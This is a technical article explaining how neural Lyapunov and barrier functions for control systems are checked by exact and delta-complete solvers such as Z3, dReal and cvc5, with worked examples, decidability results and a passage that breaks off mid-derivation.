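# Checking neural Lyapunov and barrier functions over the real numbers: solvers, bounded regions and what the guarantee means

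## What must be true of a neural Lyapunov or barrier function, and what is a verifier asked?

A Lyapunov function proves that a moving system settles at a resting point. A barrier function proves that a system never enters a set of states that its designers regard as unsafe. Both belong to control theory, the study of how changing systems behave and how to steer them, and neither requires computing the system's motion. These functions are hard to find. Abate, Ahmed and colleagues (2020) note in *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* that no general method constructs a Lyapunov function for an arbitrary nonlinear system, and many researchers now train neural networks for the purpose. Training adjusts a network until certain inequalities hold at a finite set of sample states, but the proof needs them to hold at every state, so the trained network is only a candidate. A second program,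 the verifier, either proves that the inequalities hold everywhere, which makes the candidate a certificate, or looks for a state that violates them.

### States, trajectories and closed loops

The state of a system is the list of numbers that describes it completely at one moment. For a pendulum, these are the angle and the angular velocity. In continuous time, a differential equation, dx/dt = f(x), gives the velocity of the state x, and f is called the vector field. In discrete time, a map, x_{t+1} = g(x_t), gives the next state from the present one. A trajectory is the path the state follows from a starting point. An equilibrium is a state that does not change over time, so f(x) = 0 (or g(x) = x), and authors usually choose coordinates that put it at the origin.

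Most engineered systems also have an input u, such as a motor torque, so that dx/dt = f(x, u). A controller is a rule u = k(x) that picks the input from the state. Substituting this rule into the equation gives the closed loop, dx/dt = f(x, k(x)), which depends only on the state. Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023), in *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models*, fix the controller this way before checking anything. Other work requires only that a suitable input exist at each state, which is harder to check.

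One closed loop is small enough to follow by hand:

dx/dt = −0.5x + 0.25 tanh(x)

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, with slope 1 at the origin and |tanh(x)| < |x| everywhere else. We can read the equation as the system dx/dt = −0.5x + u with the controller u = 0.25 tanh(x), a neural network with a single unit. The controller is poor because it pushes the state away from the origin, but the −0.5x term is larger in magnitude whenever x ≠ 0, so the origin is the only equilibrium.

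### The Lyapunov conditions

The idea comes from energy. Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, a set of MIT course notes, starts from a pendulum with friction. Its equation of motion has no convenient closed-form solution, but its total energy changes at the rate −b times the square of the angular velocity, where b > 0 measures the friction. The energy never rises, and it stops falling only for an instant at each turning point, so the pendulum must come to rest. A Lyapunov function V generalizes the energy to systems that have no mechanical energy to speak of. On a region D around the origin it has to satisfy three conditions:

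- V(0) = 0;
- V(x) > 0 for every other x in D;
- V̇(x) = ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0 for every x in D except 0.

V̇ is the Lie derivative, the rate at which V changes along the system's motion. The gradient ∇V lists the slope of V in each state variable, f lists the velocities, and V̇ is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. This formula depends only on the current state, so a claim about infinitely long motion becomes an inequality about single states, which makes a mechanical check possible.

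These conditions ensure that any trajectory that stays in a closed, bounded part of D converges to the origin. Along such a trajectory, V keeps falling and cannot go below zero, so it approaches some limit. Suppose that limit were a positive value c. The states in this part of D where V lies between c and its starting value form a closed, bounded set that excludes the origin. The Lie derivative is negative on this set and therefore stays below some fixed negative number. V would then fall at least at that rate and pass c after a finite time, which is a contradiction. So V tends to zero, and because only the origin has V = 0, the trajectory tends to the origin. In discrete time, the third condition becomes V(g(x)) < V(x), with no derivative.

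Sublevel sets of V can be used to show that trajectories stay in D. A sublevel set is the set of states where V(x) ≤ c for a chosen c. A set is forward invariant if no trajectory leaves it. A bounded sublevel set that lies wholly in the interior of D is forward invariant, because V would have to increase along a trajectory for it to leave. Every trajectory that starts in such a set converges to the origin, so the set is part of the region of attraction, which is the set of all starting states from which the system converges to the equilibrium. Tedrake's example is dx/dt = −x + x³ with V(x) = x²/2. Here V̇(x) = −x² + x⁴, which is negative for 0 < |x| < 1 and positive for |x| > 1, so the open interval from −1 to 1 lies in the region of attraction. The interval is the whole region, because ±1 are also equilibria. Edwards and colleagues stress that the conditions alone prove only that some region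 of attraction exists. To show that a particular set of starting states lies in the region of attraction, one has to fit that set inside a sublevel set on which the conditions hold.

For the running example, take V(x) = x². Its gradient is 2x, so

V̇(x) = 2x(−0.5x + 0.25 tanh(x)) = −x² + 0.5x tanh(x).

The Lie derivative is about −0.619 at x = 1 and about −0.0050 at x = 0.1. Since x tanh(x) never exceeds x², the Lie derivative is at most −0.5x², which is negative everywhere except at the origin. All three conditions hold on the whole real line. The bound also means that V̇ ≤ −0.5V, so V shrinks at least as fast as e^(−0.5t), and the distance |x| at least as fast as e^(−0.25t). Because the conditions can be proved by hand, the example can be used to test what each kind of verifier can and cannot confirm.

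### The barrier conditions

Safety needs less than stability. The system may wander forever so long as it never gets from an initial set of states to an unsafe set. A barrier function B has to satisfy:

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every initial state;
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state;
- Ḃ(x) = ∇B(x)·f(x) < 0 at every state where B(x) = 0.

For a trajectory to reach an unsafe state, B would have to rise from zero or below to a positive value. Since B varies continuously, there would be a last moment at which it equalled zero before becoming positive. Its rate of change at that moment could not be negative, but the third condition requires it to be. The set where B(x) ≤ 0 is therefore forward invariant, as long as trajectories stay in the domain where the conditions hold.

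*Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (2020) calls this version a "strict barrier certificate". An early statement of the method, in Prajna and Jadbabaie's *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, requires only Ḃ(x) ≤ 0 on the zero level, which is too weak to guarantee safety. For example, let the system be dx/dt = 1, with initial state −1 and unsafe state 1, and let B(x) = x³. Then B is −1 at the initial state and 1 at the unsafe state, and its Lie derivative, 3x², is 0 on the zero level, x = 0. Every condition holds, yet the system reaches the unsafe state after two units of time. Prajna and Jadbabaie also give a second version that requires Ḃ(x) ≤ 0 at all states. This avoids the flaw because B never increases along a trajectory, but it rules out many functions that would prove safety.

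Sign conventions differ between papers. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, define the safe set by h(x) ≥ 0 and use a somewhat different condition on the derivative. Setting B = −h converts their sets into the ones above. From here on, trajectories start where B ≤ 0, and the unsafe states lie where B > 0.

In the running example, suppose the system starts in [−1, 1] and states with |x| ≥ 2 are unsafe. The function B(x) = x² − 2.25 is at most −1.25 on the initial set and at least 1.75 on the unsafe set. Its zero level consists of the two points x = ±1.5, where the Lie derivative is about −1.57, and the derivative doesn't have to be checked anywhere else. For a neural barrier in several dimensions, the zero level is a curved surface with no simple description, so the verifier also has to locate it.

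### What the network computes

A feed-forward network builds its output in layers. Each unit forms a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, the activation. With one hidden layer of m units the network is

N(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_mσ(w_m·x + b_m) + c,

where the weights a, w and the constants b, c are ordinary numbers that training has set. The two activations that matter most here are tanh, which is smooth, and ReLU, which returns max(0, z) and so has a kink at zero. Edwards and colleagues give a network with two tanh units as a first exercise:

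g(x) = tanh(2 − 2x) − 3 tanh(1 − x) + 1.5

For x ≥ 0, g is never negative, because it increases with x and is about 0.18 at x = 0. If the domain extends a little further left, this is no longer true, since g drops below zero near x = −0.18. A proof about a network therefore applies only to the domain stated in it.

The Lie derivative needs the network's gradient, and the chain rule supplies it. For one hidden layer,

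∇N(x) = a₁σ′(w₁·x + b₁)w₁ + … + a_mσ′(w_m·x + b_m)w_m,

and taking the product with f(x) replaces each w_j at the end of a term by the number w_j·f(x). For deeper networks Abate and colleagues write the gradient as a product of matrices, one factor per layer. Either way the Lie derivative is an explicit formula in x, but a more tangled one than the network itself, because the slopes σ′ multiply the system's own nonlinear terms. For tanh the slope is 1 − tanh². For ReLU it is 0 or 1, so the gradient is constant on each activation region, a set of inputs on which every unit stays on or stays off. At the border between two regions the gradient jumps, and Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, replace the Lie derivative there by a one-sided rate of change.

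The function V(x) = x² is also a network, with one unit, weights equal to 1, no bias and the activation σ(z) = z². Abate and colleagues use this activation and leave out all biases so that V(0) = 0 holds by construction and needs no check.

### Why samples are not enough

Training minimizes a loss that grows with each sampled state where the candidate violates an inequality, but a candidate can pass at every sample and still fail between them. Suppose V(x) = x² is checked at a million evenly spaced states in [−1, 1], about two millionths apart. Three ReLU units can form a tent-shaped spike of height 2 that is zero outside an interval one millionth wide. Subtracting this spike from V between two samples makes V negative at the spike's peak and leaves its value at every sample unchanged. With more samples, the same construction works with a narrower spike.

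A bound on steepness does exclude the spike, because the spike's sides have a slope of four million. On [−1, 1] the Lie derivative of the running example has a slope of at most 2 in magnitude, and at x = 0.5 its value is about −0.134. It must therefore stay negative at least from 0.433 to 0.567, so one sample and the slope bound are enough to check infinitely many states. *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (2025) assumes a bound of this kind, known as Lipschitz continuity, on the barrier's derivative. But the bound has to hold at all states, which samples cannot establish either.

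Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, change the training loss. They pass whole sets of states through the network, compute an enclosure of all possible outputs, and penalize the worst value in that enclosure. A loss of zero then proves that the barrier certificate is valid. Verification therefore happens during training, which requires computing enclosures at every step.

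### The search for a counterexample

The usual arrangement keeps the two apart. The verifier has to establish a statement about all states: for every x in D other than 0, V(x) > 0 and V̇(x) < 0. Abate and colleagues turn it into its negation, a search for a single state:

there is an x in D, x ≠ 0, with V̇(x) ≥ 0 or V(x) ≤ 0.

A state that satisfies the second formula is a counterexample. If none exists, the first statement is true. The solver can check the two halves of the "or" separately, as smaller problems. For a barrier function, it searches for three kinds of counterexample: an initial state with B(x) > 0, an unsafe state with B(x) ≤ 0, and a state with B(x) = 0 and Ḃ(x) ≥ 0. The solver is often an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers has a solution and returns "unsat" if it has none.

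To check the decrease condition of the running example on D = [−1, 1], the verifier must decide whether some x ≠ 0 in D satisfies −x² + 0.5x tanh(x) ≥ 0. The correct answer is unsat, meaning no such x exists. Raising the coefficient of tanh in the system from 0.25 to 0.75 changes the left side to −x² + 1.5x tanh(x), which is about +0.097 at x = 0.5, so that point is a counterexample.

The proof depends on the solver being sound, which means it must never return "unsat" when a solution exists. Reporting a solution when none exists wastes time but doesn't make the proof invalid. The solver dReal, for instance, works with a small numerical tolerance and may return a state that only nearly breaks a condition. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) reports a successful check with dReal, at a tolerance of 0.0001, for a controlled version of the chaotic Lorenz system,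 where the controller and the Lyapunov function are networks of 80 tanh units each. Other verifiers can also return "unknown" when time runs out.

When the verifier finds a counterexample, the learner (the training program) adds it to the samples and trains again. The two alternate until no counterexample is left, though Abate and colleagues cannot guarantee that the process will end.

Their demonstration uses the system dx/dt = −x + xy, dy/dt = −y on a disc of radius 100, with a network of two squaring units. The first candidate satisfied the conditions at every random sample, but the solver found a state that violated them. The retrained candidate satisfied them at the old samples and at that state, but failed elsewhere. The solver found no violation for the third. Yarbrough and colleagues show a failed attempt on the same system, over the square from −10 to 10 in each variable. Their candidate,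 with eight ReLU units, divides the square into sixteen activation regions and violates a condition in ten of them. The system does converge to the origin, so these counterexamples rule out only this candidate. In the variant with coefficient 0.75, the origin is unstable, so no amount of retraining could have produced a Lyapunov function.

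## For which networks and systems can the conditions be decided exactly?

The functions in the formula determine whether a solver can always decide if a counterexample exists. An algorithm can decide this for every formula built from polynomials and ReLUs, but no algorithm can do so for all formulas that include sine with an unbounded variable. For tanh, the only known proof that such an algorithm exists relies on an unproved conjecture in number theory.

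### Polynomials and ReLUs

If the dynamics and the activations are polynomial, so are V and V̇, and the solver only has to compare polynomials with zero. ReLUs can also be written as such comparisons, because y = max(0, z) means that either z ≤ 0 and y = 0, or z > 0 and y = z. The weights can be written exactly as coefficients, since every floating-point number is a fraction.

These formulas belong to real-closed-field arithmetic, which combines real variables using addition, multiplication, comparisons, logical connectives, and the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists". Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide whether any sentence in this language is true. *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (Berarducci and Gallinaro, 2026) states his result together with quantifier elimination, which means that every formula has an equivalent without quantifiers. For example,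 "there is a real x with x² + bx + c = 0" is equivalent to b² − 4c ≥ 0. Eliminating every quantifier from a sentence leaves only comparisons between known numbers.

Tarski's procedure is far too slow to use, so complete solvers rely on cylindrical algebraic decomposition (CAD), which George Collins introduced in the 1970s. CAD divides the state space into finitely many cells such that each polynomial in the formula keeps the same sign throughout a cell. The formula is then either true throughout a cell or false throughout it, so checking one point per cell is enough.

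In one dimension the cuts are the polynomial's roots. In Tedrake's example, V̇(x) = −x² + x⁴ has the roots −1, 0 and 1, which leave four open intervals. The sign cannot change between roots, so one sample from each interval proves the sign throughout it, unlike the million samples in the spike example. V̇ is 12 at x = ±2 and −3/16 at x = ±1/2, so it is negative for 0 < |x| < 1 and nowhere else.

In two dimensions, CAD first projects onto the x-axis by finding the values of x at which the number or order of the roots in y changes. For the polynomial x² + y² − 1, these are x = −1 and x = 1. The circle where the polynomial is zero splits a vertical line between these values into five cells. It splits a line at either value into three, and a line outside them misses the circle and remains one cell. The plane therefore has 1 + 3 + 5 + 3 + 1 = 13 cells, stacked in columns, or "cylinders", over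 the x-axis. With more variables, CAD repeats the projection until one variable remains.

Projection is the slow part of CAD, because it combines the polynomials in pairs and raises their degrees. If there are 10 polynomials and each projection squares their number, there are 100 after one projection, 10,000 after two and 100 million after three. In the worst case, CAD's running time is doubly exponential in the number of variables. Searching for a counterexample is easier, since it only requires deciding whether some state violates the conditions. Jovanović and de Moura (2012), in *Solving Nonlinear Arithmetic*, point out that algorithms from the late 1980s solve such problems in singly exponential time, but that methods based on CAD are far better in practice.

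### How Z3 searches

Z3, an SMT solver from Microsoft Research, uses Jovanović and de Moura's NLSAT algorithm, which computes cells only when it needs them. *Proving UNSAT in SMT* (Ábrahám, Davenport and colleagues, 2021) describes the algorithm as assigning values to the variables one at a time. When an assignment cannot be completed, the algorithm finds a whole cell on which the same constraints fail for the same reason, and excludes that cell from the search.

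Consider the system dx/dt = −x + xy, dy/dt = −y with the candidate V = x² + y². Half the Lie derivative is x²(y − 1) − y², so a counterexample is a state other than the origin with

x²(y − 1) ≥ y².

Suppose the search fixes y first and tries y = −1. The inequality becomes −2x² ≥ 1, which is impossible because y − 1 is negative and y² is positive. The same is true for every y < 0, so the search discards all of these values. Trying y = 1/2 eliminates the values between 0 and 1 in the same way. At y = 0 the only solution is the origin, and at y = 1 the inequality becomes 0 ≥ 1, which is false. At y = 2 it becomes x² ≥ 4, and x = 2 completes a counterexample.

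If the domain is a disc of radius 2.5, then y = 2 allows only x² ≤ 2.25, and this conflict extends to every y from 1 to 2.5. The excluded cells now cover the disc, so the answer is unsat. This search needed only a few cells, but harder formulas can still take as much computation as CAD. According to Ábrahám and colleagues, most solvers therefore try faster, incomplete methods first.

### Lyapunov networks with squaring units

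Abate and colleagues used only squaring units and polynomial systems so that Z3 could handle the problem. They split the counterexample search into two separate queries. For polynomials, any counterexample Z3 returns is genuine, and when it reports that none exists, that is also correct.

They tested four systems that have no polynomial Lyapunov function valid on the whole space, so that a network of squaring units can succeed only on a bounded domain. They considered only states without negative coordinates, up to a given distance from the origin:

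| System | Radius | Total time | Time in Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dx/dt = −x + xy, dy/dt = −y | 500 | 12.01 s | 1.28 s |
| dx/dt = −x + 2x²y, dy/dt = −y | 100 | 0.29 s | 0.08 s |
| dx/dt = −x, dy/dt = −2y + 0.1xy² + z, dz/dt = −z − 1.5y | 1000 | 0.32 s | 0.29 s |
| dx/dt = −3x − 0.1xy³, dy/dt = −y + z, dz/dt = −z | 1000 | 33.27 s | 33.11 s |

Neural Lyapunov Control, an earlier method that uses a delta-complete solver, took between 5 and 54 seconds on these systems and timed out on domains with a radius above 1. It was faster on the first system, at 6.28 seconds, but its domain was much smaller. The restriction to nonnegative coordinates matters for the third system, where z decreases whenever z = 0 and y > 0. Trajectories therefore leave the checked region, and the inequalities alone do not prove that they converge.

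For the first system, the network has to change as the domain grows. V = x² + y² fails on large discs, but V = x² + (Ry/2)² works on a disc of any radius R ≥ 2. Its decrease condition could fail only where y > 1, and there x²(y − 1)/y² is at most x²/4, which is less than R²/4. At radius 500, two squaring units with weights 1 and 250 would therefore be enough. Abate and colleagues' procedure timed out with two units at that radius, but took 12 seconds with 50 units and 372 seconds with 200. The two-unit network could express a solution that the procedure did not find, although they suggest that small networks may lack flexibility. The procedure also timed out at radius 200 and above for all networks with two hidden layers, whose outputs are polynomials of degree four.

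### Sine

A pendulum's equation contains the sine of its angle, so Tarski's theorem does not cover it. *Schanuel's conjecture and the roots of elementary functions* (Laczkovich, 2025) traces the undecidability results to Daniel Richardson. Paul Wang later proved a form of them for functions of one variable built from x, sin x and the constants 1 and π by addition, subtraction, multiplication and composition. No algorithm can decide, for every such function, whether it has a real root, or whether it is positive anywhere.

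The difficulty comes from the infinitely many zeros of sine. Since sin(πx) = 0 exactly when x is an integer, a formula about real numbers can encode an equation in integers, and no algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have integer solutions. Even a single case can depend on number theory, as in Laczkovich's example 2 + cos x + cos x², which could be zero only if π were a ratio of two odd integers. Since π is irrational, the function has no root, but it comes arbitrarily close to zero, so no numerical check with a fixed tolerance can determine whether it has a root on the whole real line.

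On a bounded interval, sin(πx) has only finitely many zeros, so this encoding fails and the undecidability theorem does not cover a pendulum whose angle stays in such an interval. Laczkovich gives an algorithm that decides whether a function built from integers, x, sin xⁿ and cos xⁿ by addition and multiplication has a root in a given interval with rational endpoints. The proof assumes Schanuel's conjecture, on which the tanh case also depends.

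### The exponential, tanh and the sigmoid

Both tanh(x) = (e^(2x) − 1)/(e^(2x) + 1) and the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), are fractions built from exponentials. Their derivatives are polynomials in the functions themselves, so if the dynamics are polynomial, V̇ can also be written using only arithmetic and exponentials. Tarski asked whether real arithmetic stays decidable when the exponential is added. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that it does if the real form of Schanuel's conjecture is true.

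The conjecture is that if real numbers x₁, …, x_n are linearly independent over the rationals, then at least n of the 2n numbers x₁, …, x_n, e^(x₁), …, e^(x_n) are algebraically independent. Linear independence means that no combination of the numbers with rational coefficients is zero unless all the coefficients are, and algebraic independence means that no nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients vanishes at them. For 1 and e, the conjecture would imply that e and e^e are algebraically independent.

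A decision procedure needs such a fact because it must recognize when an expression is exactly zero. Computing more digits can show that an expression differs from zero but never that it equals zero. If the conjecture holds, Macintyre and Wilkie's algorithm can test whether a polynomial in x₁, …, x_n and their exponentials has a real root, and they show that this is enough to decide the whole theory. They also show that decidability is equivalent to a weaker form of the conjecture, so proving that an algorithm works unconditionally would also prove that weaker form.

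Berarducci and Gallinaro give a new proof, also assuming Schanuel's conjecture. They show that a short list of axioms about ordered fields and the equation exp′ = exp settles every sentence about the real exponential. A program could therefore decide any such sentence by enumerating proofs from these axioms until it proved the sentence or its negation. The axioms are true of the real numbers even if the conjecture is false, so whatever the program proved would be correct. The conjecture only guarantees that the program always stops. The conjecture was still open in November 2026; D'Aquino and Eterović (2026) assume it for the main theorem of *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel*.

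Restricting the question to neural networks doesn't make it easier. *Verisig* (2018) expresses the possible outputs of a sigmoid network as a formula with exponentials, so the problem is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) proves that an algorithm for verifying networks whose activations include ReLU, the sigmoid and tanh exists if and only if one exists for real arithmetic with the exponential. This limits what a solver can guarantee for all inputs, but individual formulas may still be easy to decide, as the hand proof for the running example shows.

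### Solvers for tanh in practice

Fossil 2.0, a tool by Edwards and colleagues, sends polynomial problems to Z3 and all others to dReal. Its networks can use polynomial, sigmoid, tanh, squared tanh and softplus activations. It handles stability, safety, combinations of the two, and properties such as reaching a target while avoiding unsafe states. It rounds the network's coefficients before each check, so it verifies the rounded function.

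All but one of the benchmarks have two or three states. The exception, a safety problem with eight states, used a network of ten linear units and succeeded in seven of ten runs, taking 52 seconds on average. The lowest success rate was five runs in ten, for a region-of-attraction problem using a network with squared tanh units. Edwards and colleagues expect SMT solving to scale poorly with dimension and suggest specialized ReLU verifiers or bound propagation as alternatives.

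Another solver, cvc5, can reason about exponentials without dReal's numerical tolerance, using incremental linearization. It replaces each e^z with a new variable E and solves the resulting polynomial problem. If the solution's value of E doesn't equal e^z, the solver adds a linear bound that excludes that solution and tries again. Because the exponential curve bends upwards, a tangent gives a lower bound and a chord gives an upper bound between its endpoints. Every added constraint is true of the exponential, so an answer of unsat proves that the original problem has no solution.

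Two such lines are enough for the running example. With z = 2x and E = e^z, the search for a state with V̇(x) ≥ 0 becomes

- E(1 − z) ≥ 1 + z, for z > 0;
- E(1 − z) ≤ 1 + z, for z < 0.

No counterexample exists on the real line. In the first inequality, if z ≥ 1, the left side is zero or negative and the right side is positive. For z between 0 and 1, the chord gives E ≤ 1 + 1.72z, so the left side is at most 1 + 0.72z − 1.72z², which is less than 1 + z. In the second inequality, if z ≤ −1, the right side is zero or negative and the left side is positive. For z between −1 and 0, the tangent gives E ≥ 1 + z. Multiplying by 1 − z, which exceeds 1, shows that the left side is greater than 1 + z.

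This method fails if the coefficient of tanh is 0.5 instead of 0.25. V = x² is still a Lyapunov function, because V̇(x) = −x² + x tanh(x) is negative for every x ≠ 0. But near the origin, V̇ is only about −x⁴/3, and the error of any chord that starts at the origin is larger than this margin. Each new line shrinks the interval of false solutions beside the origin, but no finite number of lines removes it. Ábrahám and colleagues classify incremental linearization as incomplete. When it makes no further progress, the solver runs until its time limit or returns "unknown".

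### The whole space and the equilibrium itself

Tarski's theorem does not require bounds on the variables, so an exact solver can check a condition on all of ℝⁿ. The guarantee that Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, prove for delta-complete solvers covers only variables in bounded intervals. The first of Abate and colleagues' systems has no polynomial Lyapunov function on the whole plane, but V(x, y) = ln(1 + x²) + y² works there. Its Lie derivative is

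V̇ = −2(x²(1 − y + y²) + y²)/(1 + x²).

V̇ no longer contains a logarithm and its denominator is positive, so Z3 only has to check the sign of a polynomial, which it can do without a bounded domain. The factor 1 − y + y² is at least 3/4, so V̇ is negative everywhere except at the origin. V also grows without limit in every direction, so its sublevel sets are bounded and every trajectory in the plane converges to the origin.

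Exact arithmetic also allows the check to include states arbitrarily close to the equilibrium. V and V̇ both tend to zero there, and a solver with a fixed tolerance cannot tell a very small negative number from zero. Edwards and colleagues therefore remove a small region around the origin when they use dReal, but not when they use Z3. Neural Lyapunov Control likewise checks the conditions only at distances between 0.1 and 1 from the origin, which leaves open whether trajectories converge to it. For dx/dt = −x³ and V(x) = x², V̇ is −2x⁴, which is −0.00000002 at x = 0.01. An exact solver can still prove that V̇ is negative at every x ≠ 0.

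## How does a delta-complete solver such as dReal work, and what do its two answers mean?

A delta-complete solver takes formulas that contain tanh, sine and exponentials, and it always stops on a bounded region. In exchange, only one of its two answers is exact. "Unsat" means that the formula has no solution, while "delta-sat" means that a slightly relaxed version of the formula has one. Because unsat is the answer that proves a certificate, the approximation can make a valid candidate fail the check but cannot make an invalid one pass. The best-known solver of this kind is dReal, an open-source program that Gao, Kong and Clarke introduced in *dReal* (2013).

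### The relaxed formula

The user picks a tolerance δ, a positive fraction such as 0.001. The delta-weakening of a formula replaces every equation f(x) = 0 with |f(x)| ≤ δ, and every inequality f(x) ≥ 0 or f(x) > 0 with f(x) ≥ −δ. Gao and colleagues define it only for equations, so they first rewrite f(x) ≥ 0 as f(x) − v = 0, where v is a new variable that ranges from 0 to a number above the maximum of f. Weakening this equation also gives f(x) ≥ −δ. The limits on the state variables don't change, so the weakening adds no states outside the region.

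Any solution of the original formula also solves the weakened one, but not the other way round. The delta-SMT problem is to return one of two answers for a formula with bounded variables:

- unsat: the formula has no solution;
- delta-sat: its delta-weakening has a solution.

When both statements are true, either answer is correct. An algorithm is delta-complete if it always stops and always returns a correct answer.

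For the decrease condition, the solver looks for a state with V̇(x) ≥ 0, so its answer depends on m, the largest value of V̇ on the region. If m ≥ 0, such a state exists and the solver must return delta-sat. If m < −δ, even the weakened formula has no solution and the solver must return unsat. If −δ ≤ m < 0, the candidate is valid but the solver may return either answer. In the running example on [0.5, 1], m is about −0.134, at x = 0.5. With δ = 0.001 only unsat is correct, but with δ = 0.2 either answer is correct.

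### Why a tolerance makes the problem decidable

An exact solver has to recognize when an expression is exactly zero. The relaxed problem avoids this difficulty because both answers are correct when m is between −δ and 0. Suppose a program computes m with an error below δ/4. If the result is less than −δ/2, then m is certainly negative, and unsat is correct. Otherwise m is certainly greater than −δ, and delta-sat is correct. *δ-Decidability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) extends this argument to every formula with bounded variables. It replaces "there exists" with a maximum, "for all" with a minimum, "or" with the larger of two values and "and" with the smaller, so that the formula becomes one computable number.

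In their paper on delta-complete procedures, they give a more direct proof for formulas without "for all". It uses a modulus of continuity, a rule that says how close two states must be for the function values to differ by less than a given amount. For functions built from arithmetic, exponentials and sines, an algorithm can compute such a rule on any closed, bounded region where they are defined. For an inequality f(x) ≥ 0, the procedure runs as follows:

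1. Find a distance ε such that f changes by less than δ/4 between any two states closer together than ε.
2. Lay a finite grid over the region so that every state is within ε of a grid point.
3. Compute f at each grid point with an error below δ/8.
4. If some computed value is at least −δ/2, return delta-sat. The true value there is above −5δ/8, so the weakened formula holds.
5. Otherwise return unsat. The true value is then below −3δ/8 at every grid point, and therefore below −δ/8 at every state.

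This procedure again combines samples with a slope bound, but the bound now comes from the formula and holds everywhere. In the running example, V̇ has a slope of at most 2 on [0.5, 1]. With δ = 0.001, a grid spacing of 0.0002 is fine enough and gives 2,501 points. The same spacing in six state variables would need about 2.4 × 10²⁰ points, so the procedure shows that the problem is decidable but is impractical for solving it.

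Gao and colleagues use constructions like the following to show that the theorem needs both the bounds and the tolerance. For any computer program, let a be the number whose kth binary digit after the point is 1 if the program has stopped within k steps and 0 if it hasn't. A solver can compute a to any accuracy, but a = 0 exactly when the program never stops, and no algorithm can decide that for every program. A tolerance removes the problem, because finitely many digits are enough to establish either a ≠ 0 or |a| ≤ δ. The problem returns if a variable x is unbounded, because ax = 1 has a solution exactly when a ≠ 0, and the same is true of the weakened condition |ax − 1| ≤ δ for any δ below 1.

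dReal's need for bounds also affects ordinary problems. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes certificates and several solvers check them. One barrier condition contained a cosine and had to hold on the whole plane, so dReal could not accept it. Another solver, cvc5, timed out after 30 seconds. A language model then wrote a proof, on its third attempt, that was accepted by Lean, a program that checks formal proofs.

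Gao and colleagues also show that the relaxed problem is NP-complete for formulas with polynomials, exponentials and trigonometric functions, which puts it in the same class as deciding whether a formula of true-or-false variables can be satisfied. It is in NP because each grid point is short to write down and quick to check, although there are exponentially many of them. If the formula may also contain solutions of differential equations with a Lipschitz-continuous right-hand side, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, because computing such a solution can already be that hard. Lyapunov and barrier conditions use the vector field but not its trajectories, so they stay in the easier class. But a single grid point is evidence for delta-sat, and a certificate needs unsat, for which the solver may have to cover the entire region.

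### Pruning and splitting boxes

dReal uses interval constraint propagation, which covers easy parts of the region with large boxes and hard parts with small ones, instead of using a uniform grid. The method uses interval arithmetic, which computes with ranges of numbers. For example, [1, 2] + [3, 5] = [4, 7], and [1, 2] − [3, 5] = [−4, −1]. Evaluating a formula this way on a box gives an interval that contains every value the formula takes there, and usually some that it doesn't.

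Pruning uses these intervals to cut away parts of a box that cannot contain a solution. Gao and colleagues give the example x − y² = 0 with x in [1, 2] and y in [0, 4]. On the upper half of y's range, [2, 4], the left side lies in [1, 2] − [4, 16] = [−15, −2]. Zero is not in this interval, so y must be in [0, 2]. Solving the equation for y narrows the range further, to [1, √2]. When pruning makes no more progress, the solver splits the box. Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao (2018), in *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals*, write the loop for an equation f(x) = 0 roughly like this:

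```
boxes = [starting box]
while boxes is not empty:
    take a box B from boxes
    prune B until it stops shrinking
    if B is empty:
        continue with the next box
    if the interval for f on B is wider than delta:
        split B in half and put both halves in boxes
    else:
        return delta-sat and B
return unsat
```

The last test guarantees that delta-sat is correct. A box that survives pruning has an interval for f that contains zero. If that interval is no wider than δ, then |f(x)| ≤ δ at every state in the box, so every state in it satisfies the weakened formula. For an inequality f(x) ≥ 0, the upper end of the interval is at least zero, so the same width limit gives f(x) ≥ −δ throughout the box.

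Gao and colleagues' version splits until the box itself is narrower than some width ε, chosen small enough that f varies by less than δ across the box. They prove that the loop is delta-complete for a suitable ε if and only if pruning never enlarges a box, never removes a solution, and, if it leaves anything, the interval for f on what is left contains zero. Only the second requirement matters for unsat, because a pruning step that removed solutions could discard every box and return unsat even when a solution exists.

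The loop handles constraints that must all hold together, but a Lyapunov query also contains an "or". dReal therefore combines the loop with a SAT solver, a program for true-or-false formulas, which lists the sets of constraints that would make the formula true. The loop checks each set, and the final answer is unsat only if every set is impossible. *ksmt*, a method that rules out false solutions with linear bounds, is also delta-complete on bounded problems, according to *The ksmt calculus is a δ-complete decision procedure for non-linear constraints* (2021).

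dReal's default tolerance, δ, is 0.001. In an example from its documentation, the solver looks for x, y and z between 0 and 10 that satisfy sin(x) + cos(y) = z. It returns a box around x = 1.2474, y = 8.9294 and z = 0.0684 that is less than 0.0007 wide in each variable. Over this box, sin(x) + cos(y) − z varies by about 0.0009, just under δ. The equation has exact solutions nearby, but the solver's answer alone doesn't prove that.

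### The running example, box by box

On a box [a, b] with a > 0, plain interval arithmetic bounds the two terms of V̇(x) = −x² + 0.5x tanh(x) separately. The first is at most −a² and the second at most 0.5b tanh(b), so

V̇(x) ≤ −a² + 0.5b tanh(b).

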